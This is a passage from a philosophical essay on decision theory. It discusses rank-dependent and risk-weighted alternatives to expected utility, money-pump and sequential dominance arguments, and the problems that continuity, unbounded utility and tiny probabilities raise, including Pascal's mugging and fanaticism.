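The rule also poses a problem for anyone who sees expected utility as a theory of instrumental rationality, which is supposed to take an agent's ends as given. Broome acknowledges that his rule conflicts with this idea, because applying it requires judging what she cares about. James Dreier instead distinguishes outcomes whenever the agent actually prefers one to the other, and Philip Pettit does so whenever they differ in a property that she desires or dislikes. Neither rule requires judging her ends, but applying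 either one requires knowing more about her mind than her choices reveal.

Suppose a woman cares only about how much money she ends up with, feels no regret and says that one \$0 is as good as another. If she still prefers A to B and D to C, redescribing the outcomes under Broome's, Dreier's or Pettit's rule will not reconcile her preferences with independence. Anyone who thinks she is rational has to reject the axiom, as theories that weight probabilities non-linearly do.

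## Theories that weight probabilities non-linearly

A theory can permit the Allais choices by keeping the utilities and changing the numbers that multiply them when we evaluate a lottery. These numbers are called *decision weights*. Under expected utility, an outcome's decision weight is its probability. We can instead apply some function $w$ to each probability, with $w(0) = 0$ and $w(1) = 1$, and value a lottery at $\sum_i w(p_i)\,u(x_i)$.

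Someone who follows this rule will sometimes choose a plainly worse lottery. Let her utility be proportional to dollars and let $w(p) = p^2$. A sure \$10 is worth 10 to her. A coin toss between \$10 and \$11 is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 11 = 5.25, so she takes the sure \$10, although the toss never pays less and may pay more. A function that exaggerates small probabilities makes her overvalue lotteries with many unlikely prizes. If a 1 percent chance has a weight of 0.05, then a draw from 100 tickets with different prizes, all between \$98 and \$99, is worth at least 100 × 0.05 × 98 = 490 to her, and she will give up a sure \$100 for it.

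No other non-linear $w$ fixes this. Two almost equal prizes with probabilities $p$ and $q$ should together count for about as much as one prize with probability $p + q$, so $w(p+q)$ has to equal $w(p) + w(q)$. The only non-decreasing function that meets this condition and gives certainty a weight of 1 is $w(p) = p$. Kahneman and Tversky weighted each probability separately in their original 1979 version of prospect theory. They handled the problem by supposing that people first edit their options and discard any they can see are dominated.

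### Weighting the chance of doing at least as well

The economist John Quiggin published a better solution in 1982, which starts from another way of writing an average. In an example from Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*, a lottery pays \$1 with probability 1/2, \$2 with probability 1/4 and \$4 with probability 1/4. The player is sure of \$1, has a 1/2 chance of getting at least \$1 more, and has a 1/4 chance of getting another \$2 on top of that. The expected value is therefore 1 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 2.

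*Rank-dependent* theories apply a function $r$ to these chances of doing at least as well, instead of to the probability of each prize. With $r(p) = p^2$, the lottery is worth 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375. In general, list the outcomes from worst to best as $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let $q_j$ be the chance of getting $x_j$ or something better. The value of the lottery is

$$u(x_1) + \sum_{j=2}^{n} r(q_j)\left[u(x_j) - u(x_{j-1})\right],$$

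where $r$ never decreases, $r(0) = 0$ and $r(1) = 1$.

One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a higher chance of reaching some level. A rank-dependent agent never prefers the dominated lottery, because a higher chance of reaching a level can't lower $r$, and $r$ multiplies only increases in utility. If $r$ is strictly increasing, she always strictly prefers the dominating lottery. The toss between \$10 and \$11 is now worth 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 10.25.

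The rule still assigns each outcome a decision weight, which is $r$ applied to the chance of doing at least as well minus $r$ applied to the chance of doing strictly better. In Buchak's example, the weights are 3/4 for \$1, 3/16 for \$2 and 1/16 for \$4. They add up to 1, as they do for any $r$. The \$2 and \$4 prizes are equally probable, but the \$2 prize gets three times the weight because it ranks lower.

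These theories keep a restricted form of separability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their axioms require an agent to ignore shared outcomes only when all the acts involved rank the events in the same order from worst to best. In the Allais table, ticket 1 is worse than tickets 12 to 100 under option B but better than them under option C, so the restricted axiom doesn't connect the two choices. Yaari's theory is the special case in which utility is proportional to money and $r$ accounts for all of a person's attitude to risk.

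### Prospect theory's weights

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman revised prospect theory to make it rank-dependent. For gains, they proposed the weighting function

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left[p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right]^{1/\gamma}},$$

and estimated $\gamma$ at 0.61. For losses they used the same form with 0.69 and applied it to the chance of doing at least as badly. The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a popular alternative in 1998:

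$$w(p) = \exp\left(-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

| Chance of doing at least as well | Tversky and Kahneman, γ = 0.61 | Prelec, α = 0.65 | $p^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.455 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.793 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.951 | 0.9801 |

The first two functions have graphs shaped like a reversed S, above the diagonal for small chances and below it for large ones. Prelec's crosses the diagonal at $1/e$, or about 0.37, whatever the value of $\alpha$. A 1 percent chance of the best prize counts as much as 5 or 6 percent would under expected utility, which helps explain why people buy lottery tickets. Similar weights for losses help explain why they insure against rare disasters. The functions are steepest near 0 and 1. With Tversky and Kahneman's numbers, going from a 10 percent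 chance to an 11 percent chance adds 0.009 to the weight, while going from 99 percent to certainty adds 0.088, about ten times as much.

Kahneman and Tversky offered prospect theory as a description of behavior. It holds that people evaluate gains and losses from a reference point, which can shift with the wording of a problem even if the final amounts of money stay the same. The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes in a handbook chapter on decision theory that most people regard such sensitivity to wording as irrational. The theory's fit with the data is therefore little evidence that it is rational to weight probabilities non-linearly.

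### Buchak's risk function

Buchak defends that view in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory a person has a utility function $u$, a probability $p(E_i)$ for each event, and a *risk function* $r$. If an act $f$ yields $x_i$ in event $E_i$, again listed from worst to best, its *risk-weighted expected utility* is

$$REU(f) = u(x_1) + \sum_{j=2}^{n} r\!\left(\sum_{i=j}^{n} p(E_i)\right)\left[u(x_j) - u(x_{j-1})\right].$$

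Setting the risk function to $r(p) = p$ gives expected utility. A risk-avoidant person has a convex $r$, such as $r(p) = p^2$, so benefits she would get only in the best few cases count for proportionally less. Suppose $r(p) = p^2$ and she assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, \$1 million and \$5 million.

| Option | Risk-weighted expected utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: \$1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
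| B: 0.10 chance of \$5 million, 0.89 chance of \$1 million | $r(0.99) + r(0.10)$ = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| C: 0.11 chance of \$1 million | $r(0.11)$ = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| D: 0.10 chance of \$5 million | 2 × $r(0.10)$ = 0.0200 | 0.20 |

She prefers A to B and D to C, whereas an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose B and D. Compared with the sure million, B offers one more unit of utility on ten tickets and one less on one ticket. But she gives the ten good tickets a total weight of 0.01 and the bad one a weight of 1 − 0.9801, or 0.0199.

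Buchak shows that her theory permits the Allais preferences only if $r(0.11) - r(0.10) < 1 - r(0.99)$. She concludes that $r$ has to be convex, but this inequality compares only how much $r$ increases over two short intervals. Tversky and Kahneman's function isn't convex, yet it satisfies the inequality, with 0.009 on the left and 0.088 on the right.

Buchak argues that we need a risk function as well as a curved utility function, because people can have different reasons for caution that can't be distinguished within expected utility theory. A person with the risk function $r(p) = p^2$ and utility proportional to money values a coin toss between nothing and \$100 at \$25, as does an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the square root of money. If we add \$100 to both prizes, the first person values the toss at \$125 and the second at about \$146. The second person is less cautious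 now because her caution comes from how much she needs money when she has little of it, and she is sure of getting at least \$100.

The economist Matthew Rabin published a result in 2000 that supports her. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer whose utility curve never bends upward would refuse a coin toss between losing \$100 and gaining \$110, however rich or poor they were. Then they must also refuse a toss between losing \$1,000 and gaining *any* sum. The first refusal implies that a dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much to them as it would be if they were \$210 poorer. Because this holds at every level of wealth, the value of further dollars shrinks so fast as they get richer that even an unlimited prize adds only a limited amount of utility.

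A risk function avoids this result. If $r(0.5) = 0.45$ and utility is proportional to money, the small toss is worth −100 + 0.45 × 210 = −5.5, so she refuses it. But she would accept a toss that risks \$1,000 to gain \$1,300, since it is worth −1,000 + 0.45 × 2,300 = 35. Refusing the first toss and accepting the second seems a far more ordinary kind of caution.

### A third part of instrumental rationality

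To choose a means to her ends, a person has to judge how much she values each end and how likely each act is to bring it about. Buchak argues that the person must also decide how to pursue her ends as a whole, for instance whether to secure something moderately good or take a chance on something much better. Two people can value every sum of money alike, agree on all the odds and still make that decision differently.

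In Buchak's theory, the risk function $r$ describes how much weight a person gives to a probability $p$ of doing better than the worst outcome. According to Buchak, it is neither a belief nor a desire. A risk-avoidant person doesn't think bad results are more likely than they are, and she needn't dislike risk itself, as she might dislike noise. Someone who always picks the option with the best worst case has $r(p) = 0$ for every $p$ below 1. Expected utility theory permits only $r(p) = p$. Buchak accepts that this function is rational but thinks others are too, just as it is generally accepted that there is more than one rational utility function.

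Her representation theorem derives a unique probability function and a unique risk function from preferences, along with a utility function that is unique up to its zero and unit. It can separate the probability function from the risk function because they affect choices differently. Someone who thinks rain is 70 percent likely, values dollars linearly and has a risk function that squares probabilities will pay at most 49 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if it rains, and 9 cents for one that pays \$1 if it doesn't. These prices add up to 58 cents rather than \$1, so they can't be the bettor's probabilities. Zynda's objection still applies, because one could rescale the bettor's beliefs and adjust the risk function to match.

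Richard Pettigrew, in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory does. According to Thoma, he does this by redescribing the outcomes so that a guarantee becomes one of the things a person wants, whereas Buchak treated it as part of how the person pursues what they want. Like the appeal to regret, this suits someone who values peace of mind better than it suits someone who wants only money.

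Others reject expected utility but think Buchak chose the wrong replacement. The person with $r(p) = p^2$ finds a sure \$25 exactly as good as a coin toss between nothing and \$100. If a second coin toss decides which of the two she gets, the arrangement is worth $r(0.75)$ × 25 + $r(0.25)$ × 75 = \$18.75 to her, so she would pay up to \$6.25 to avoid randomizing between two options she likes equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) defend a theory that permits risk aversion but whose agents are always indifferent to randomizing between equally good options.

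### The Allais choices in two stages

The main argument against all these theories concerns choices over time. Suppose a woman has to choose between options A and B, but learns something first.

1. Someone draws a ticket and announces whether it is one of tickets 12 to 100.
2. If it is, she gets \$1 million and has nothing to decide.
3. If it isn't, she chooses between a sure \$1 million and a gamble that pays \$5 million on ten of the eleven remaining tickets and nothing on the other.

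Planning to take the sure million amounts to option A, and planning to gamble amounts to option B. A second decision tree is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, so the same two plans amount to options C and D. If she reaches the third step, she faces the same choice in both trees.

With $r(p) = p^2$ and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the gamble at that step is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, and the sure million is worth 1. She therefore prefers the gamble when she considers that choice alone. This agrees with her preference for D in the second tree but conflicts with her preference for A in the first.

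A *naive* agent ignores her later choices. She plans to take the million, so she values the tree at 1. But if she reaches the third step, she gambles instead, so from the start she actually has option B, worth 0.9901.

A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will choose later and plans around it. She knows she will gamble if she gets the chance, so the tree is worth 0.9901 to her. If her utility is proportional to money up to the first million, she will pay any fee below \$9,900 to exchange the whole tree for a sure million. But she could have had the million without a fee by entering the tree and taking it at the third step. This is a money pump, but it works only on an agent who looks ahead.

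A *resolute* agent sticks to her plan. She plans at the start of the tree to take the million, and she takes it if she reaches the third step, even though she would gamble if she faced the same choice without an earlier plan. She gets option A and pays nothing.

### Paying not to know

The sophisticated agent can also be averse to information. Suppose she may choose between A and B now, or first find out, for free, whether the ticket is one of tickets 12 to 100. If she chooses now, she takes A. If she finds out first, she will choose B's gamble whenever her choice matters, so finding out leaves her with B. She would therefore pay up to \$9,900 not to find out.

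An expected-utility maximizer never has to do this. The statistician I. J. Good gave a well-known proof in 1967, though Ramsey and Savage had earlier versions. If $e$ ranges over the things she might learn, and she updates her probabilities on what she learns, then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e).$$

The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Whatever she learns, the best act given that evidence is at least as good as the act she would have chosen without it. This remains true when we average over the possible results, so free evidence never makes her worse off in expectation.

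The last step fails for the risk-avoidant woman because the value she gives a plan isn't the average of the values she would give it after each announcement. If she learns that the ticket is one of the 89, she values the two plans equally. If she learns that it is one of the 11, she prefers the gambling plan. But before the announcement, she prefers the other plan.

Buchak defends such a woman's refusal to look by distinguishing epistemic from instrumental rationality. Evidence may be worth having for anyone who wants accurate beliefs, but whether to gather it before a choice is a question about means to ends. This defense is coherent, and the refusal in the example has an intelligible motive, since looking would lead her to run a 1 percent risk of getting nothing. But if she looks, she will run that risk because she then prefers to. She is giving something up to protect herself from her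 own later judgment, even though her ends won't have changed and her information will have improved. She lacks the excuse of Ulysses, the usual example of a sophisticated agent, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected the sirens' song to change what he wanted.

### Hammond's premises

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that this kind of trouble refutes every alternative to expected utility. The philosopher Edward McClennen restated the argument more exactly in 1990, and Thoma gives his version with three premises:

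- *Coincidence*: in a decision tree, an agent should choose as she would if she had to settle on a whole course of action at the start.
- *Dynamic separability*: at a later point in a tree, she should choose as she would if the rest of the tree were a new problem.
- *Dynamic consistency*: she should not make plans that she can foresee she won't carry out.

The third step of the two Allais trees offers the same choice, so dynamic separability requires her to make the same choice in both. If she takes the million, coincidence requires her to choose A and C when she chooses in advance. If she gambles, it requires B and D, so she can't choose A and D. With some technical assumptions, the same reasoning yields expected utility in general.

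| Agent | What she does in the first tree | Premise she violates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to take the million, then gambles | Dynamic consistency, and also coincidence |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that she will gamble, and pays to avoid the choice if she can | Coincidence |
| Resolute | Plans to take the million, and does | Dynamic separability |

Hardly anyone defends the naive agent. Machina and McClennen both reject dynamic separability. Machina argued in 1989 that dynamic separability is so close to the independence axiom that assuming it begs the question. If a person's preference between two options may depend on what else could happen, it may also depend on what could have happened but didn't. In his example, a mother has one treat and would rather toss a coin for it than give it directly to either her son or her daughter. She tosses the coin and the girl wins. The boy appeals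 to his mother's preference for tossing a coin and asks her to toss again. She can reasonably refuse, because he has already had his chance.

The charge of begging the question seems too strong, since sophisticated agents accept dynamic separability and still violate independence. The mother's case is also weaker than it appears, because once fairness counts as part of the outcome, she can refuse to toss again without any special theory of choice. The woman in the Allais tree, by contrast, cares only about money, and at the third step the other 89 tickets can no longer affect how much she gets.

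McClennen's alternative is a restricted form of resolute choice. He thinks a person who has adopted the best plan has a reason to carry it out, and his resolute agent ends up better off than a sophisticated one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences to honor a plan "would seem to defy the very notion of preference." If the agent cares about keeping to her plans, that concern should count as part of the outcomes. Otherwise, it is unclear how taking the million serves her ends at the moment she takes it.

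Buchak considers two replies, giving up dynamic separability and giving up coincidence, and argues that at least one works. Someone who gives up coincidence holds that the order in which choices and information arrive can matter, even if the result is sometimes unfortunate. Thoma points out that one can deny coincidence as a general principle and still count the sophisticated agent's payments against her preferences.

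### Gustafsson's dominated plan

In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020), Johan Gustafsson tries to make the argument work without relying on coincidence. He develops Howard Raiffa's idea of letting a coin decide which pair of options the agent faces. On heads she chooses between A and B, and on tails between C and D. Someone takes a dollar off every outcome of A and D, so that a prize of nothing becomes a loss of a dollar. Her preferences for A over B and D over C are strong enough to survive this, so she chooses A on heads and D on tails.

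Before the toss, that plan gives her a 0.05 chance of \$5 million, a 0.5 chance of \$1 million and a 0.45 chance of nothing, and she loses a dollar in every case. The opposite plan, B on heads and C on tails, gives her the same chances without losing the dollar. By following her preference at each choice, she ends up with a lottery that is worse by any standard.

Gustafsson's argument assumes four requirements of rationality:

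1. A strict preference survives if one makes every outcome of the preferred option slightly worse.
2. If one lottery's outcomes match another's in probability and each is better than its counterpart, one should prefer the first lottery.
3. An agent should never follow a plan if she prefers the prospect of another plan that is available to her at that point.
4. Rational preferences never force an agent, in any possible situation, to violate a requirement of rationality.

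Defenders of rank-dependent theories can find little to object to in the first two. Buchak accepts a stronger dominance principle than the second, and theorists originally weighted ranks in order to avoid dominated lotteries. The dispute is therefore about the last two.

The third requirement applies at every point in the tree, including after the toss. A resolute agent who follows the opposite plan will choose B on heads, although she would prefer A if she faced that choice afresh. Machina and McClennen therefore have to reject the third requirement, or say that what would have happened on tails still affects which option she prefers. A sophisticated agent can't carry out the opposite plan, because she foresees that she would abandon it on either result. Her defender might say that the plan isn't available to her, but Gustafsson counts a plan as available if she could intentionally follow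 it, and only her own preferences prevent her from doing so. The defender must then reject the fourth requirement and accept that an agent with rational preferences can do badly in some decision trees.

If the argument succeeds, it rules out both the Allais and the Ellsberg preferences, but it doesn't by itself establish expected utility. Gustafsson shows this with a deliberately odd theory in which outcomes are good, neutral or "cancelling". The value of a lottery is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that is negative. A good outcome is then better than a neutral one, but if each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, the two resulting lotteries are equally good, which violates independence. The theory still satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, and the argument about the coin doesn't rule it out. To exclude such theories,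 Gustafsson has to add a stronger dominance principle and assume that rational preferences are complete and transitive.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends those further axioms by similar means and devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. I think the sequential argument is a real challenge to the Allais agent, who must either act against a present preference or pay to avoid a choice that she could have made well. Whether this makes her irrational depends largely on Gustafsson's fourth requirement, and even expected utility maximizers can violate it. Suppose someone may name any whole number and receive that many units of utility. Whatever number she names, she would have preferred to name a larger one, so her preferences force her to follow a plan worse than another available plan. Gustafsson acknowledges such cases and suggests limiting his requirements to choices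 among finitely many options.

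## Continuity, tiny probabilities and unlimited stakes

Suppose a woman prefers \$2 to \$1 and prefers \$1 to death. By continuity, some gamble between \$2 and death is exactly as good for her as a sure \$1. If the chance of death in that gamble is made slightly lower, she must prefer the gamble to the sure \$1. She therefore ought to accept some nonzero chance of death for an extra dollar.

This is less mad than it sounds, because the axiom sets no minimum for the chance of death. Suppose she is indifferent between \$1 for certain and a gamble that pays \$2 but carries a one in ten million chance of death. Then the step from death to \$1 is about ten million times as large on her utility scale as the step from \$1 to \$2. An agent who is indifferent at one in a trillion trillion also satisfies continuity.

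Most people also take such risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who would refuse any gamble between \$10 and death would presumably cross the street to pick up a \$10 bill they had dropped, despite a very small chance of being killed by a car. Someone could answer that she crosses streets without thinking about the danger and would stop if she took her values seriously, but then she would also have to give up nearly everything she does for pleasure.

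Some people would still refuse despite this reply. A father may drive his daughter to get ice cream and still refuse a dollar to expose her to a smaller risk of death. If he objects to being someone who sells his child's safety, the outcomes include more than \$2, \$1 and death, and his refusal doesn't violate the axiom. A believer who thinks heaven is infinitely good is a clearer counterexample. She prefers any chance of heaven, however small, to any earthly good, so for her no gamble between heaven and nothing is exactly as good as a pleasant afternoon.

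### Ranked lists of utilities

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved a version of the theorem without the continuity axiom. Preferences that satisfy the other three axioms follow a ranked list of utilities $u_1, u_2, \dots$. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u_1$. She considers $u_2$ only if the two lotteries tie exactly on $u_1$, and $u_3$ only if they also tie on $u_2$. Such preferences are called *lexicographic*, because dictionaries order words by their first letters and use later letters only to break ties. With $n$ outcomes, the list needs at most $n - 1$ utilities.

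An online post, *Math appendix for "Why you must maximize expected utility"*, shows how to find the first utility. The original proof matched each outcome $x$ with an equally good lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Without continuity there may be no such lottery, but there is still a threshold probability of the best outcome above which the lottery is better than $x$ and below which it is worse. These thresholds serve as $u_1$, and a lottery with a higher expected $u_1$ is always better. Lotteries with the same expected $u_1$ form a set with fewer dimensions, and repeating the procedure within that set gives the next utility.

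The agent described earlier puts survival before money. She won't accept any risk of death for \$100, so the threshold for surviving with nothing is 1. Her first utility is therefore 1 for survival, with or without the money, and 0 for death. Her second utility is the amount of money. Suppose she has three ways to travel to a meeting.

| Route | Chance of death | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 2 in a million | \$0 |
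| Train | 2 in a million | \$50 |
| Private car | 1.999999 in a million | −\$10,000 |

She prefers the train to the bus because the risks are exactly equal. But she prefers the car to both, and pays \$10,000 to reduce her chance of death by one in a trillion.

In real choices, two options almost never carry exactly the same risk of death. In the probability triangle, the lotteries with a given chance of death form a vertical line, and almost any small change to a lottery moves it off that line. An uncertain agent who ranks survival first will therefore base nearly every choice on survival. Even when choosing between sandwiches, she will pick the one she is less likely to choke on. She still prefers more money to less, but that preference hardly ever affects what she does.

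She could avoid this by treating nearly equal risks as equal, as some designers of reinforcement-learning systems do with ranked objectives. But she would then violate transitivity, like the person who ignored differences of a dollar.

Dropping continuity doesn't help someone who objects to weighting outcomes by their probabilities, since a lexicographic agent still weights each outcome's $u_1$ value by its probability. For nearly all pairs of lotteries, she chooses as an expected-utility maximizer with utility function $u_1$ would.

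### Prizes without limit

The basic theorem allows utility to be unbounded. An agent whose utility equals the number of lives she saves satisfies all four axioms, provided that each lottery has only finitely many prizes. If lotteries may have infinitely many, there is a version of the St Petersburg game that Bernoulli's logarithmic utility doesn't resolve. Because her utility has no upper limit, there are prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. A lottery $S$ that gives the $n$th of these with probability $1/2^n$ has infinite expected utility, because each prize adds at least 1. The same happens with logarithmic utility for money if the prizes grow much faster than in Bernoulli's game.

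Adding $S$ to the lotteries that the axioms cover would conflict with continuity. To show this, we need one more principle, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call outcome-outcome dominance in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Under this principle, if $A$ turns out at least as well as $B$ whatever happens, then $A$ is at least as good as $B$.

1. Let $S_N$ pay the same as $S$ if the first heads comes within $N$ tosses, and nothing otherwise. Its expected utility is at least $N$. By dominance, $S$ is at least as good as $S_N$, so $S$ is better than a prize with a utility of 1.
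2. If nothing has a utility of 0, continuity requires some probability $p$, strictly between 0 and 1, such that a $p$ chance of playing $S$, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good as the prize worth 1.
3. But by dominance that mixture is at least as good as a $p$ chance of playing $S_N$, which is worth at least $pN$. If $p$ is one in a million, choosing $N$ = 2,000,000 makes this at least 2. For any other $p$, a large enough $N$ also makes it more than 1.

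So no $p$ can satisfy continuity. A similar argument with worse and worse prizes shows that utility must be bounded below. If all four axioms and dominance hold for lotteries with infinitely many prizes, utility must be bounded. Beckstead and Thomas trace the conflict with continuity back at least to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1965.

Unbounded utility also has a stranger consequence. Suppose a woman holds a ticket for one game of this kind, and a ticket for a second, independent game is available. Whatever prize she wins in the first game will be finite, so she would trade it for the second ticket. Yet before either game starts, the two tickets are equally good.

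Restricting the axioms to lotteries with finitely many prizes allows utility to be unbounded, but unbounded utility has troubling consequences even for lotteries with a single prize.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The table shows how two agents value the tickets, one whose utility is the number of years $t$ and one whose utility is $t/(t+100)$, which never reaches 1.

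| Trades made | Years | Probability | Expected utility, unbounded | Expected utility, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 9,960 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 99,501 | 0.99402 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.994 | 994,015 | 0.99392 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻²¹ | above 10⁴⁹'⁹⁷⁸ | below 10⁻²¹ |

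The first agent accepts every trade. After 50,000 of them, her ticket offers a vast number of years but almost certainly won't work, and she dies that night. The second stops after five trades. She would refuse the sixth however many years the devil offered, because even a utility of 1 with probability 0.999⁶ is worth slightly less to her than the ticket she has.

In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, the first agent is *reckless*, because she would give up any sure good for any nonzero chance of a large enough finite prize. The second is *timid*, because she sometimes refuses a slightly lower probability of winning, however much the prize increases. Anyone who is neither must violate transitivity, because she prefers each ticket to the one before it but does not prefer the last ticket to the first.

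The trilemma doesn't depend on expected utility. In Buchak's theory, a chance $p$ of a prize with utility $u$ is worth $r(p)u$ if getting nothing is worth 0. With $r(p) = p^2$, a probability of one in a million counts as one in a trillion, so the prize needs a million times the utility it would need under expected utility, and such a prize exists if utility is unbounded.

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) describes how someone could exploit a reckless agent. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return with extra days of happy life. Suppose the man values the wallet as much as ten such days and thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that the stranger can keep the promise. If the stranger offers 10¹⁷ days, the promise has an expected value of 100 days, so the man should hand over his wallet. He can keep the wallet if his probabilities fall at least as fast as the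 promises grow, but the axioms don't require this.

A reckless agent can also end up with a ranked list of utilities. Suppose she thinks she has some chance of living happily forever. For any finite number of years, she prefers a tiny chance of some much larger finite number. Living forever is better still, so she must also prefer the same tiny chance of living forever. The infinite prize then comes first on her list, and she violates continuity as the believer did. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that could build a utopia but spends nearly all its resources looking for an infinite good that it is almost sure can't exist.

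Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts that we should sometimes give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. He puts little trust in the intuition against this because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the intuition, but they aren't evidence for the opposite view. A chance of one in 10²¹ is also far smaller than the chances in these studies, and someone can understand the difference and still refuse the devil's last ticket.

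### What a bound costs

A bound on utility stops the mugger, but it makes an agent nearly indifferent among very large prizes. With the utility function $t/(t+100)$, where $t$ is in years, all the years beyond the first trillion add less than a third as much utility as the first second. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone whose utility from 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit would refuse to exchange this toss for one that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails.

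Some people may find this acceptable for their own lives, since a person might have had enough after a billion years. It is harder to accept when the prizes are lives saved, because the thousandth life saved seems worth as much as the first. Wilkinson argues that multiplying all the prizes by the same number shouldn't change which of two lotteries is better. A bounded utility function violates this principle. Suppose an agent's utility from saving $n$ lives is $n/(n+100)$. She prefers a 0.9 chance of saving two people (expected utility 0.018) to saving one for certain (0.010). But when the prizes are multiplied by 1,000, she prefers saving 1,000 people for certain (0.909) to a 0.9 chance of saving 2,000 (0.857).

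A defender of the bound can reply that the second sort of caution is reasonable when so many lives are at stake. But the theory was supposed to be about the means to an agent's ends, whatever those ends are. If she wants to save as many people as possible, and cares equally about each, requiring her utility to level off seems to change what she wants.

Beckstead and Thomas also object that a timid agent's choices can depend on distant events that she can't affect. The same agent can illustrate this if $n$ is now the number of happy lives that exist. A draw from 10,000 tickets decides what happens both here and in a distant galaxy.

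| | Tickets 1–5,000 | Tickets 5,001–5,005 | All other tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X creates here | 1 billion lives | 0 | 0 |
| Option Y creates here | 0 | 1 million lives | 0 |
| The distant galaxy has, in any case | 1 million lives | 0 | 0 |

If the distant galaxy were empty, she would choose X, which is a thousand times as likely to create lives and would create a thousand times as many. But once she counts the distant lives, X gives her a utility of almost exactly 1 on half the tickets, or 0.5 on average. Y gives her a utility of 0.9999 on 5,005 tickets, or about 0.5004 on average. She chooses Y because, on the tickets where X would help, the distant lives already bring her utility close to its limit.

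Wilkinson applies the same objection to the past. If the total number of good lives in history affects how close an agent is to the limit, the agent may have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help today. The agent may also favor long shots of a different kind, as in Beckstead and Thomas's example of a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good too. If the historians are right, a benefit to everyone alive would add almost nothing to the value of the world. The utopia's leaders might therefore pass up that benefit for one that helps only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true.

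### A contradiction on the other side

The galaxy objection seems to assume that adding the same distant lives to two options never changes which is better. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls this principle Separability and shows that it also causes problems for unbounded utility. He uses three lotteries whose prizes are numbers of happy lives. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, then tosses a separate bonus coin.

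- $W$ creates 2 lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 on the third and so on.
- $X$ creates 1 life if the bonus coin lands heads. On tails, it creates one life fewer than twice as many as $W$.
- $Y$ is the same as $X$ with heads and tails exchanged for the bonus coin.

$X$ creates 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4 and 7 with probability 1/8. $W$ has the same probabilities, but each prize is one life larger. If more lives are always better, $W$ stochastically dominates $X$, and it dominates $Y$ for the same reason.

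Now suppose one lottery takes place here and another in a distant galaxy, with the same coins deciding both. By Separability, two copies of $W$ are better than $X$ and $W$ together, which are better than $X$ and $Y$ together. But however the coins land, one of $X$ and $Y$ creates 1 life and the other creates one fewer than twice as many lives as $W$. Together, $X$ and $Y$ therefore always create exactly as many lives as two copies of $W$, so the two pairs are equally good, which contradicts the ranking.

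Anyone who thinks that more lives are always better must therefore give up either Separability or stochastic dominance for such lotteries. A critic of bounded utility can still make the galaxy objection by restricting Separability to simpler lotteries, such as those with finitely many prizes. That restriction seems reasonable to me, but it weakens the objection, because the critic can then claim only that distant lives shouldn't affect which option is better in simple cases, rather than in all cases. Russell does not take a side on whether recklessness is right, and he finds all the consistent views very strange.

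### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to refuse the devil's last ticket is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, an idea that Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. As usually stated, the rule depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. An even chance of ten more happy years is well above any plausible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways. If each way counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability below the threshold, and the rule gives no reason to want the extra years.

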